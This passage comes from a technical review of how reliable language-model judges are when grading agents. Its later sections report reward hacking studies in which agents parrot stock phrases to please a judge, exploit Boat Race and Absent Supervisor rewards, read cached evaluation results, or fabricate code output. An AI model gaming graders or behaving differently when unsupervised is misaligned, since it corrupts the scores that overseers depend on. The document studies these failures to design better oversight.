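Measuring that flip rate across more than two versions weakens the bound. With three versions, a run counts as a flip if any verdict differs, which means at least one of the three is wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least a third of the flip rate, compared with at least half for two versions.

The abstract reports a "fragility paradox": models that were better at picking the next view gave verdicts that were no steadier, and sometimes less steady, when the order or appearance of the images changed. It explains this by saying that weak models give nearly every run the same verdict however the images are presented, while stronger models try to follow what happened, so a change in presentation can alter their verdicts.

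That explanation is plausible, but the full paper's figures give little support for ranking models by this task. Its ten main judges picked the right view on 17.5% to 28.2% of 103 questions, where guessing would give 25%. Guessing would often produce a spread that wide. Hiding the action or replacing it with a wrong one raised or lowered accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. The full paper does not repeat the claim that next-view accuracy is linked to steadiness.

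In the full paper, reversing the order of the images changed 136 of 1,080 verdicts from right to wrong and 92 from wrong to right, a flip rate of 21%. Each flipped verdict was wrong in one of the two orders, so the average error rate across both orders was at least 10.6%. But Zhang and colleagues did not subtract disagreement between identical reruns from the flip rate, and none of their 180 comparisons for individual models and conditions was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

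Judges gave different verdicts on a single combined storyboard than on separate images for 36% of the successful runs, but accuracy barely changed, because 277 verdicts became correct and 274 became wrong. The two versions also differed in prompt wording and in when the models ran, so the different verdicts can't be attributed to the layout.

The full paper adds two tasks. In the first, the judge identifies which object the agent picked up first and what happened to it. In the second, the judge sees a successful example and decides whether another run achieved the same goal. The table shows results on the second task for 432 matched pairs of successes and failures, with a coin flip for comparison.

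| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 93% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The prompt did not state the goal, so some of these judges may have misunderstood the criterion. To find out how much of the difficulty came from reading the images, the researchers tested two models on 98 matched pairs, giving them images, selected facts from the simulator, or both. The facts did not include the goal or the outcome.

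| Judge | Images | Facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 93% | 99% |

These figures are the shares of pairs that the judge got fully right. The robot studies did not compare text, images and both in this way. In these simple grids, facts written as text helped both models greatly, and adding the images helped only one of them further. Each model also had to name the task and its objective. With images alone, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict but got the task or its objective wrong in 41% of cases.

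GridWM-Judge varies images, their order and the wording of the prompt. It doesn't compare different ways of writing the same state, so its flip rates can't predict how often a judge would change its verdict if the state were written as a character map instead of coordinates.

### A general tool for testing judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library from the RAND Corporation that automates part of such an audit. The library makes new versions of the texts a judge has to grade. Some should keep their grade, such as paraphrases, longer or shorter versions, and copies with different spacing. Others should get a different grade, such as an answer rewritten to break the grading rules. The library also repeats unchanged texts to measure random variation, and lets a person accept, correct or reject each new version.

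The researchers tested four judges on school essays (PERSUADE) and on two collections of potentially harmful answers, with about ten texts per test. The table gives the judges' average scores.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text, repeated | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Changed spacing, three tests | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that format changes harm judges' performance more than paraphrasing does, except on FORTRESS. The first row weakens that conclusion, because on PERSUADE the judges did about as badly with unchanged texts as with changed spacing. The scores for changed texts also measure agreement with the expected grade, so a judge that makes the same mistake before and after a change fails the test even though its verdict stayed the same.

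For agents, the library edits the transcript of a run so that it breaks or satisfies the grading rules. One language model plans the edits and another carries them out. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts edited to break the rules, compared with 2 of the 16 edited to satisfy them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations and the other three judges missed 2 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

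The library can help test a judge that reads logs or written reports, but its spacing test, which inserts extra spaces within lines, is unsuitable for character maps. In the example map, two extra spaces in front of the wall would move it two columns to the right and appear to open the direct path to the key. "Right" would then be a bad move, and a judge would be correct to change its verdict. New versions of a map should come from the simulator's state, not from edits to the text.

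## Reducing the errors: computed relations, drawn maps, tools and simulators

An audit can show whether a judge misread its text or lacked a fact, and the two errors need different repairs. A judge misreads less when it has less to work out. Helping a judge read its text doesn't supply a missing fact, so repairing an omission requires changing what the judge can see or having a program give the verdict instead. Nearly all the evidence on misreading comes from models that played games or answered questions about scenes, so applying it to judges is an inference.

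### Letting the renderer do the geometry

In the example grid, the judge has to find a path around the wall before it can tell whether "right" was a good move. The renderer can find that path with a breadth-first search. It labels the key's cell 0, the open cells next to it 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the agent. The result is exact and takes almost no computing time. The renderer can also look up what lies next to the agent, which gives this text:

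```
Rows count down from 0 at the top. Columns count right from 0 at the left.
Before: agent at row 3, column 1.
  Up: wall. Right: open. Down: open. Left: open.
  Shortest walk to the key, around walls: 4 steps.
Action: move right.
After: agent at row 3, column 2.
  Up: open. Right: open. Down: open. Left: open.
  Shortest walk to the key, around walls: 3 steps.
```

The judge now only has to see that 3 is less than 4. A program could do that too, so no judge is needed if walking distance is the only criterion. The computed lines are worth printing when distance is one of several criteria, for instance when a user has also asked the agent not to disturb someone asleep in the room.

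A computed line can introduce its own error. Suppose the renderer prints "distance to the key: 2" before the move and "distance to the key: 3" after it. Both step counts are correct if walls are ignored, but a judge that relies on them will reject "right", even if the text also lists the wall and the judge could have found the path itself. The label should therefore name the kind of distance. If a bug makes the search treat locked doors as open, the distance will be wrong in every episode where such a door blocks the way, and these errors don't average out over many verdicts.

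Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, tried milder help on arcade-style games drawn as character maps. The models they tested had flipped the vertical axis, confused rows with columns, and mistaken distant objects for adjacent ones. To address these errors, the researchers added object coordinates to the prompt, such as "row=3, col=4", and guidance to assess what lies in each adjacent direction.

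The measured gains are tiny. With coordinate tags, GPT-4o-mini went from 0 to 2 wins in 25 attempts at Aliens, and from 0 to 1 at Escape. It still won no games of Boulderdash, Zelda or two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. None of these differences is statistically significant. The comparison covers only the tags. The main experiments always used both additions, so they don't isolate the effect of the second.

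The choice of model mattered far more. In Escape, Gemini 3 Flash won 96% of attempts and GPT-4o-mini won 4%. In Boulderdash, all nine models lost every attempt regardless of the help they were given, although a conventional search program won 56%.

When the player picks up a key, the player's name in the symbol list changes from "nokey" to "withkey". Li and colleagues also found that some models then concluded that the player had disappeared. A renderer for a judge should prevent this misreading by keeping one symbol for the agent and adding a line such as "carrying: key".

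Computed relations help only with questions the designer foresaw. They also need a state to compute from, which a renderer for a website or a written log may not have.

### Asking the judge to draw the layout

A judge that has only a prose description can try to turn it into a map. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*. The descriptions related objects in pairs, for example by placing one to the upper left of another. Each problem had up to eight objects, and the model had to work out the relative position of two of them.

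Models were better at reading maps than at drawing them. When GPT-4.1 described a finished map, 72.5% of its statements were right, but the maps it drew showed 53.6% of the described relations correctly. The gap was 13 to 27 percentage points for all six models without special training. The table shows how maps affected the answers.

| Model | Description only | Draws a map, then answers | Description and correct map |
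|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to draw | 82.2% | 79.1% | 84.9% |

A correct map helped every model, although character maps did worse than coordinates in the maze studies. Here the map was compared with a set of pairwise relations that the reader had to chain together, and the map already showed the combined result. There were also no walls to trace a route around. A renderer that has the state should therefore supply the map or the coordinates instead of leaving the judge to draw a map. Drawing can still help in some settings, as it did for one of Wong and colleagues' acting models on a fetching task.

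Training on 4,000 examples of drawing maps raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7 points even when it drew nothing. The trained model still did worse when it drew a map first, so the table doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that its maps support its reasoning. The training also cut the model's accuracy from 83.2% to 78.6% when it had only a correct map to read, so it is a poor choice for a judge that receives maps. The trained model improved on three other spatial tests. It gained 43 points on one of them, but a version trained only to read maps gained 44, so drawing can't explain that gain.

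A drawn map can also be used to check the model's answer. The model answers first and draws the map in a separate turn, and a program then tests whether the map supports the answer. For the untrained Qwen3-30B, the map and the answer agreed in 51% of cases. The answers were right in 89% of those cases and, by calculation, in about 59% of the others. The check doesn't require correct labels, so a designer could use it to pick out verdicts for a person to review. When the model drew the map first, the two agreed more often (59%), but the answers that matched the map were right less often (76%), probably because the model fitted its answer to a faulty map.

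### A world model the judge can query

A world model here is an explicit description of where everything is that a program builds and the language model can consult. *World2Mind* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from video of real rooms. Its software estimates depth, picks out the objects, and writes a text that gives each object's position, outline and orientation on the floor plan and states which objects contain others.

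They gave this text to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 without any images. With neither images nor text, both models had scored close to random guessing on questions about the rooms. With the text, they scored much higher, and on object sizes and route planning they came close to their results with full visual input. So a written state can contain most of the information needed to answer these questions. But the text still came from cameras and contains any mistakes the software made.

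Those mistakes appear when the models have both the video and the software. GPT-5.2's average rose from 46.7 to 54.0 out of 100 and Claude's from 38.4 to 56.0, but GPT-5.2 got worse at counting objects (52.5 to 47.4), and Gemini 3 Pro got much worse at judging their size (71.3 to 57.7). The group's follow-up, *AlloSpatial* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a failure that could explain such drops, in which the model treats a noisy reconstruction as ground truth. To prevent this, the model is prompted to collect evidence from the images and the text separately and then resolve any conflict, but the scores fell despite these instructions. The newer version also lists how many measured points support each object, a rough sign of confidence that any renderer working from cameras could print.

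*Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of a world model from an AI model's ability to use it. The study used 1,050 questions about scenes photographed from several positions, such as what lies to the left of a bottle from a given viewpoint. Each question came with a true map of the positions and headings of the objects and cameras on a 10×10 grid. One version of each model read the map as text. The other version worked with the map in a physics engine, writing short programs to turn the camera, measure distances and look at the resulting view.

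| Model | Images only | True map as text | True map in the engine | Estimated map in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.5% | 41.5% | 84.2% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.3% | 44.8% | 82.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7% | 71.8% | 98.3% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.7% | 81.3% | 94.1% | 72.7% |

The second and third columns of results use the same facts, so the difference between them comes from misreading. In the bottle question, the camera faced left on the map. Working from the text, Qwen3.5-27B named the object toward the left of the map, which was straight ahead of the camera, not to its left. With the engine, it turned the camera left and named the correct object. Extra thinking time was not the main reason for the gain. The same model reached only 77.8% when it reviewed its answers over several turns without the engine, but 95.6% with the engine's measurements alone.

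In these tests, the engine represented every object as a cylinder of fixed size and computed only geometry, not physics. A judge of the example grid could get the same benefit from two small functions, one that applies an action and one that returns the shortest walk. The closest case with an actual judge is Dong and colleagues' GPT-4.1, which could use Python to count visits to a goal. Cylinders would be too crude for the robot and the cup, because the verdict depends on the cup's handle.

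An exact calculation from a wrong state gives a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues measured how quickly this happens by damaging the true map before Qwen3.5-27B used it.

| Change to the true map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| One object moved by 1 cell | 92.1% |
| One object moved by 3 cells | 87.8% |
| One camera turned by up to 30° | 98.1% |
| One camera turned by 90–180° | 76.7% |

Small errors in angle did no harm because the questions ask for rough directions. A judge deciding whether a gripper touches a cup would not have that margin for error. The maps the system estimated from photographs contained many errors at once and recovered only 72% of the annotated objects and viewpoints, so accuracy in the last column of the first table is much lower. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote the map itself, without the specialised vision software, accuracy with the engine fell to 41.3%, below its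 result with images alone.

A model can also override a tool's correct result. When asked what was to the left of a toy train from a certain viewpoint, Kimi K2.5 turned the camera left and the engine returned a window. The model then took "left" to mean the train's own left and answered "wall". It answered correctly in its other two runs. A tool can't determine which frame of reference a question uses, so a judge's prompt should state it, even if the judge can calculate everything else.

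### Supplying the missing state

A map or an engine built from an incomplete text has the same gaps as the text. The designer has to go back to the environment to fill them, most simply by adding the missing facts to the text. If the designer can't predict which facts a case will need, the judge can query the environment directly, which raised the scores of both tool-using judges in *AJ-Bench*.

Querying the environment works only if its state hasn't changed since the run. *AJ-Bench* leaves out shopping and travel tasks because prices, ratings and web addresses change quickly. A judge that opens a shop's website a week after the run may find that the product the agent chose as the cheapest no longer is, and reject a choice that was correct at the time. Saving a copy of the state at the end of each run and having the judge query that copy avoids this, and also keeps the judge from changing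 the live system.

Another option that takes fewer resources is to compute what changed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, the judge receives the completion criteria and a list of database changes for each run. This list is usually far shorter than the database, and it also shows side effects if it covers every table the agent could modify. The researchers checked the judge against three experts who labelled 100 runs using exactly the same information. Like the human labels for the MiniHack maps, this comparison tests how well the judge reads the information but can't detect whether something is missing from it.

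If a program can compute the verdict, it can replace the judge. Most real criteria, however, combine parts that a program can check with parts that need a judge, and *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide them. It simulates a home with devices such as lights, air conditioners and washing machines. Its 600 test episodes include requests that an agent can carry out and requests that it can't, for example because the bedroom has no air purifier.

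When the request calls for a physical change, the simulator checks the outcome. For "turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes", it moves its clock forward to the right moment and reads the state of the lights. It also checks that the agent looked up the devices in the room first, so that a lucky guess doesn't pass. The simulator checks 250 of the episodes this way.

In the other 350, success depends on what the agent tells the user, and a language model judges the reply. The test's designers recorded that the air purifier is missing when they built the episode, and the prompt includes this fact, so the judge only has to decide whether the agent recognised the problem and explained it. On 70 episodes, Cohen's kappa was 0.826 between the judge and people, and 0.913 among the people themselves, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

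With this division, each check misses some errors. An agent that sets the lights correctly but tells the user something false would still pass the simulator's check. When the request is impossible, the judge reads the agent's steps, but no program confirms that the devices stayed as they were. GPT-4.1 sometimes changed a device in such cases. For example, when asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, it switched on the one in the living room. Running both checks on every episode would cover these cases but require one more judge call.

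The result of the simulator's check also depends on its timing. GPT-4.1 often set lights to change over two or three seconds, but the simulator read the brightness immediately. Waiting three more seconds raised GPT-4.1's success rate on one type of request from 44% to 62%. The stricter score is defensible because the prompt had asked for immediate changes, but whoever writes a verifier has to choose deliberately when it checks the result.

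A program may also check something different from what the judge assessed. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a programmed check and a language-model judge both assessed whether agents' answers were grounded in their records. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but mostly because both rejected most answers, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The check passed 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. These figures imply that only about four in ten of the answers the judge accepted had passed the check, which contradicts the paper's inference that the judge requires everything the check does and more. Before replacing one with the other, a designer should compare both with human labels.

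### Voting across renderings

Another way to reduce misreading is to show the judge several renderings of the same transition and take the majority verdict. If each of three renderings leads to a wrong verdict with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

For *e* = 20%, this is 10.4%. Asking three times with the same rendering, as the SimuHome judge does, only removes random variation. It doesn't help if the judge misreads that format every time.

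Voting can't correct an omission that all the renderings share. If coordinates, a character map and a set of sentences all leave out the wall at (2,1), no rule for combining the verdicts can recover it. In the example grid, the likely result is a unanimous vote against "right", which is as wrong as a single verdict but looks more trustworthy.

Errors are rarely independent either, because some cases are hard in any format. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) combined two ways of presenting the same multiple-choice options, one in reverse order and one with only the two leading candidates. Errors under the two presentations correlated at 0.34 in one group of models and 0.39 in another. At a correlation of 0.35, a judge that errs in 20% of cases under each of two renderings is wrong under both in 9.6% of cases, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. Using both presentations to settle disputed answers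 raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5% in the group of smaller models and from 86.7% to 87.5% in the other.

Two other studies are more encouraging. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had models answer several rewordings of a question, and the majority answer usually matched or beat the best single rewording. A vote across different models was usually more accurate than the worst model but less accurate than the best. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested visual puzzles, which are closer to grid environments. A small network solved significantly more of them when it voted over 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle than when it saw only the original. The network had been trained on such transformations, but a general language model may not have been. None of these studies tested judges that vote across different renderings of an environment's state.

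Voting can increase errors if the renderings differ in quality. With independent error rates of 5%, 30% and 30%, the majority is wrong 11.1% of the time, more than twice as often as the best rendering alone. The designer should measure each rendering's error rate before combining them. The voting rule should also reflect which mistake is more harmful. If an action is accepted only when the judge accepts it under all three renderings, and each rendering has an independent error rate of 20%, then 0.8% of bad actions are accepted and 48.8% of good ones are rejected. That rule might suit a last check before an irreversible action, with a person reviewing the rejections, but it would be useless as a training reward.

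### Which remedy to try first

Fixing omissions comes first because they limit what every other remedy can achieve. For misreading, it makes sense to start with the repairs that use the fewest resources per verdict.

1. Write a program for every part of the criterion that can be computed from the state, and leave only the rest to the judge.
2. Add the facts that the one-change test shows to be missing, or give the judge read-only access to a saved copy of the state.
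3. State the coordinate convention, and print the state after the action and any relations that the judge would otherwise have to calculate.
4. Try a stronger model. This takes minutes to test, and in the gridworld and game studies it made a larger difference than most changes to the text.
5. Give the judge functions for measuring and simulating if the questions vary too much for the renderer to anticipate them.
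6. Vote across renderings if the remaining errors differ from one rendering to the next. Three renderings triple the cost of each verdict.
7. Ask for a drawn map only when no program has the state, and use it after the verdict as a check. Training a judge to draw comes last, since it needs thousands of examples and may weaken the judge's reading of maps.

After each change, the designer should rerun the audit's paired good and bad transitions, along with some new pairs that were not used to choose the repair.

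## Deciding how far oversight can rely on the verdicts

Repairs lower a judge's error rate but rarely bring it to zero. How much the remaining errors matter depends on how the verdicts are used. An error rate that does little harm in a benchmark can be dangerous in a filter, and worse in training, where the agent can learn to repeat behavior the judge wrongly approved.

### Filtering actions before they run

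A filter runs an action only if the judge accepts it. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans, 100 of them invalid. In the 2023 Blocksworld study, GPT-4 accepted 98.2% of valid plans and 84.4% of invalid ones. At those rates, about 884 valid and 84 invalid plans would pass the filter, so 8.7% of the passing plans would be invalid, hardly better than the original 10%. If the judge accepted only 5% of the invalid plans, that share would fall to about 0.6%.

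The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the ratio of bad actions to good ones:

odds after the filter = odds before × (false acceptance rate / true acceptance rate)

The Blocksworld rates give a ratio of 0.86, so the filter barely changes the odds. The 84.4% comes from a system that gave the judge up to 15 chances to approve a plan. With the error rates from the later test, in which the judge assessed each plan once, 2.4% of the accepted plans would be invalid and the filter would block about 140 valid ones. Newer models do much better on fully described plans, but they can't recover a fact that the description omits.

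Retries weaken even a good judge. A judge with a 5% false acceptance rate and independent errors will approve at least one of 15 invalid plans 54% of the time. Small risks also add up over repeated use. If 0.6% of accepted plans are invalid, a robot that runs 50 of them a day will run at least one invalid plan on about a quarter of days.

When bad actions are rare, most of the actions the filter rejects are good. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad, the judge with the 5% rate rejects nine or ten of them, along with 180 good ones. A person who reviews the rejections sees about 19 good actions for every bad one, and may start approving rejected actions out of habit.

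### Grading and ranking agents

A judge's errors also distort an agent's score. If the agent really succeeds in a share *s* of its runs, the judge reports

pass rate = false acceptance rate + *J* × *s*

where *J*, called Youden's index, is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. If the judge has the same two rates for every agent and *J* is positive, the ranking stays correct, although the gaps between agents shrink.

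The judge may recognise one agent's successes at a higher rate than another's if the rendering suits that agent's way of working. Suppose agent A edits files with scripts and agent B clicks through menus. A record made of clicks and screenshots shows more of B's work, so the judge recognises more of B's successes.

| | Agent A, scripts | Agent B, menus |
|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 70% | 60% |
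| Successes accepted | 75% | 95% |
| Failures accepted | 10% | 10% |
| Pass rate reported | 55.5% | 61% |

The judge is right on 86% of all runs but ranks the worse agent first. Evaluators can correct the scores by labelling a sample of each agent's successes and failures to estimate the judge's false acceptance rate and *J* for that agent. Subtracting the false acceptance rate from the agent's pass rate and dividing the result by *J* gives the true success rates of 70% and 60%.

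This example is hypothetical, but there is evidence that error rates depend on the model under test. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, a term they also use for language-model judges. One judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model that wrote them had become stronger. If the judge accepted every right answer, two models that were each right half the time would score 66% and 92% at those rates. Programmed graders have the same problem. Thirteen frontier models exploited script-based graders of tool use at rates ranging from 0% to 22.3%.

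The designer should measure these rates on runs that were not used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories of code agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Some agents in the same work could read cached results from earlier evaluations. Across six test suites, the runs that exploited the cached results all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

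### Why systematic errors matter more in training

Most of the training studies below use a method called GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average reward more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the judge's errors are random. After GRPO rescales the rewards, good attempts lead bad ones on average by

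*J* / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, the agent improves, and noise affects only the speed. If *J* is zero, it drifts, and if *J* is negative, it gets worse. The agent must also succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce.

The Blocksworld rates give a *J* of about 0.14. When half the attempts are bad, the lead is about a quarter of a perfect judge's. A judge this weak is a very poor filter, but an agent could in theory still learn from it, as long as its errors are random.

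Omission errors are systematic. In the example grid, a judge whose text omits the walls rejects both good moves, "left" and "right", and accepts one of the two bad moves, "up". If the agent tries all four moves equally often, *J* at the agent's cell is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and training pushes the agent towards the wall. The average *J* over the whole grid may still be high, because most cells have no wall in the way.

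In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added random and systematic errors to a correct checker of arithmetic answers to compare their effects on learning. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did systematic false rejections, because the models could learn to avoid them. For example, one model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected every correct answer in English.

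Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", models added the word and kept most of their correct reasoning, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of right answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

Another test accepted answers close to the right one, as a judge might if it reads rounded sensor values. Almost every answer soon earned a reward, and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start but a worse result, probably because it pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low. By analogy, a robot whose judge sees rounded positions could learn to stop anywhere within the rounding error.

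The judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to the damage. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. For each kind of worthless answer, they first multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

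A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a less accurate judge, at 93.3%, was exploited in only one of three. No judge was exploited on easy problems. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to give worthless answers sometimes, because such answers were otherwise too rare. Their test suggests that a useful audit for agents would be sampling their runs before training and looking for bad behaviour that is both common and often accepted.

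Adding judges may not help. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much independent information as two independent votes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a jury keeps the errors its members share. It also finds that exploiting an error carries over beyond the training tasks when the error is tied to a form of answer, but not when it is tied to a single answer. The error caused by a renderer that always omits walls is probably tied to a form of answer, since the omission affects every maze.

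### An agent that learned to please its judge

In the grid environments of *VAGEN*, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters sees an image, describes the current state, predicts the next one and acts. GPT-4.1 nano compares the description and the prediction with text generated from the true state, such as "target is above and at the same column as the player". The description and the prediction can each earn up to half a point per turn. The environment separately rewards completing the task.

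The researchers saw agents exploit this judge, most clearly in FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice. Early in training, the agents' descriptions varied with the scene, but the agents later settled on stock phrases, such as predicting that the player would be at the gift, which marks the goal. In the printed examples, this prediction appears even when the goal is still above and to the right of the player. The paper says such phrases reliably satisfied the judge, but does not report how often the judge wrongly accepted them.

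The judge's text included the true positions it needed, so the problem was more likely a criterion that was too lenient or a small model that applied it badly. The remedy was to limit the language model to converting the agent's description into a structured list, which a program then compares with the true state. In Sokoban, the agent also loses 0.1 points if it repeats one of its most common sentences when that sentence matches the state poorly.

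The judged reward was still useful. Combined with a method for assigning credit to individual turns, it raised the average score across five types of task from 0.76 to 0.82. The Sokoban score rose from 0.61 to 0.79, but the FrozenLake score rose only from 0.71 to 0.74. In separate training tests, the judged reward also helped without that method.

### Training on a reward that misses the goal

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. Some of these environments have both an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. A program computes both rewards, so applying the results to language-model judges is an inference.

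In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Qwen2.5 models trained on this reward learned to step back and forth over one tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about +22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with about +50 for completing laps. A judge that approves each forward step without seeing the whole run could create the same incentive. Rewarding the change in a state's score, as Lin and colleagues did, would remove the gain from going back and forth.

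In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always counts the shortcut as a violation. The 14B model reached an observed reward of about +40 and a hidden reward of about +25. Both rewards were near the bottom of the scale before training, so training created the gap but also raised the hidden reward. This result is milder than the paper's general conclusion that training on the observed reward fails to improve hidden performance.

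The researchers tried assigning credit to single steps more precisely, prompting the models to explore, and giving them a longer history, but none of these stopped the models from settling on the shortcut. The models found this rewarding strategy so quickly that they never discovered the safe one. The same training worked well in Distributional Shift, where the reward matched the goal.

### When an imperfect judge still helps

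In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the strongest case for tolerating errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks and randomly reversed the rewards for whole groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training on average, though the data are consistent with a loss of almost 3 points. Each reversed group pushes the model in the wrong direction, but at this rate there are four correct groups to outweigh it.

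They also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges, with one training run per judge. The score is the average share of tests passed, and the untrained model scored 0.487.

| Source of reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30B parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4B parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Even the weak judge improved the model considerably. But after the peak, the true score fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Someone who watched only those rewards would have continued training and ended up with a worse model. The researchers acknowledge that the random reversals do not represent a judge with persistent blind spots. The maze agent trained on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences also suggests that imperfect verdicts can help.

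An imperfect judge is therefore a reasonable source of reward if the agent already succeeds sometimes, the judge scores good attempts above bad ones in every common type of situation, and the agent has no easy way to produce more of the behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts. Since the agent may find one during training, the designer should also track its true score on separate tasks, using a verifier or human labels, and stop training when that score falls.

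Occasional true rewards can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker for one training step in ten, the models that had stalled mostly recovered. The model that had collapsed needed the correct checker every second step.

### When a verdict can stand alone

When a judge is used as a filter, the decision can start by comparing the cost of checking the actions it accepts with the damage bad ones would do. If a check costs $2 and catches every bad action, and 0.6% of accepted actions are bad, checking pays for itself once a bad action does more than about $333 of damage. With the Blocksworld rates, the threshold is about $23. Both thresholds depend on an accurate estimate of the error rate. A judge that makes no false acceptances in 300 independent tests could still have a rate of about 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no false acceptances.

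Overseers can rely on a verdict without further checks if a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, no agent trains on the verdict, and an audit has covered similar cases from the same agent. Using verdicts to sort runs for a person to read meets these conditions. So does using them to compare two agents, if the gap between the agents is much larger than the judge's errors could explain.

A verifier is necessary if the verdict supplies reward, decides a release or authorises something costly, such as a large refund. In training and grading, the verifier can check a random sample plus the highest-scoring runs, where exploitation is most likely. When the judge filters actions, the verifier has to check every costly one. If no program can check the outcome, people have to label it instead.

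Before an irreversible action, a person should open the database or look at the scene, because someone who reads only the judge's text is missing the same facts as the judge. This check is unnecessary if a verifier can establish everything that matters. In software, it can often be avoided by making a backup or delaying the action, so that someone can still undo it.

Physical actions rarely allow that, so they need the strictest rule, under which the judge can stop an action but never authorise it. Before a robot cuts a cable, for example, a sensor should confirm that the cable carries no voltage, and a person with a clear view should confirm that the blade is on the right cable. If something blocks the view or the cable moves after the person approves, the robot has to wait for a new check.
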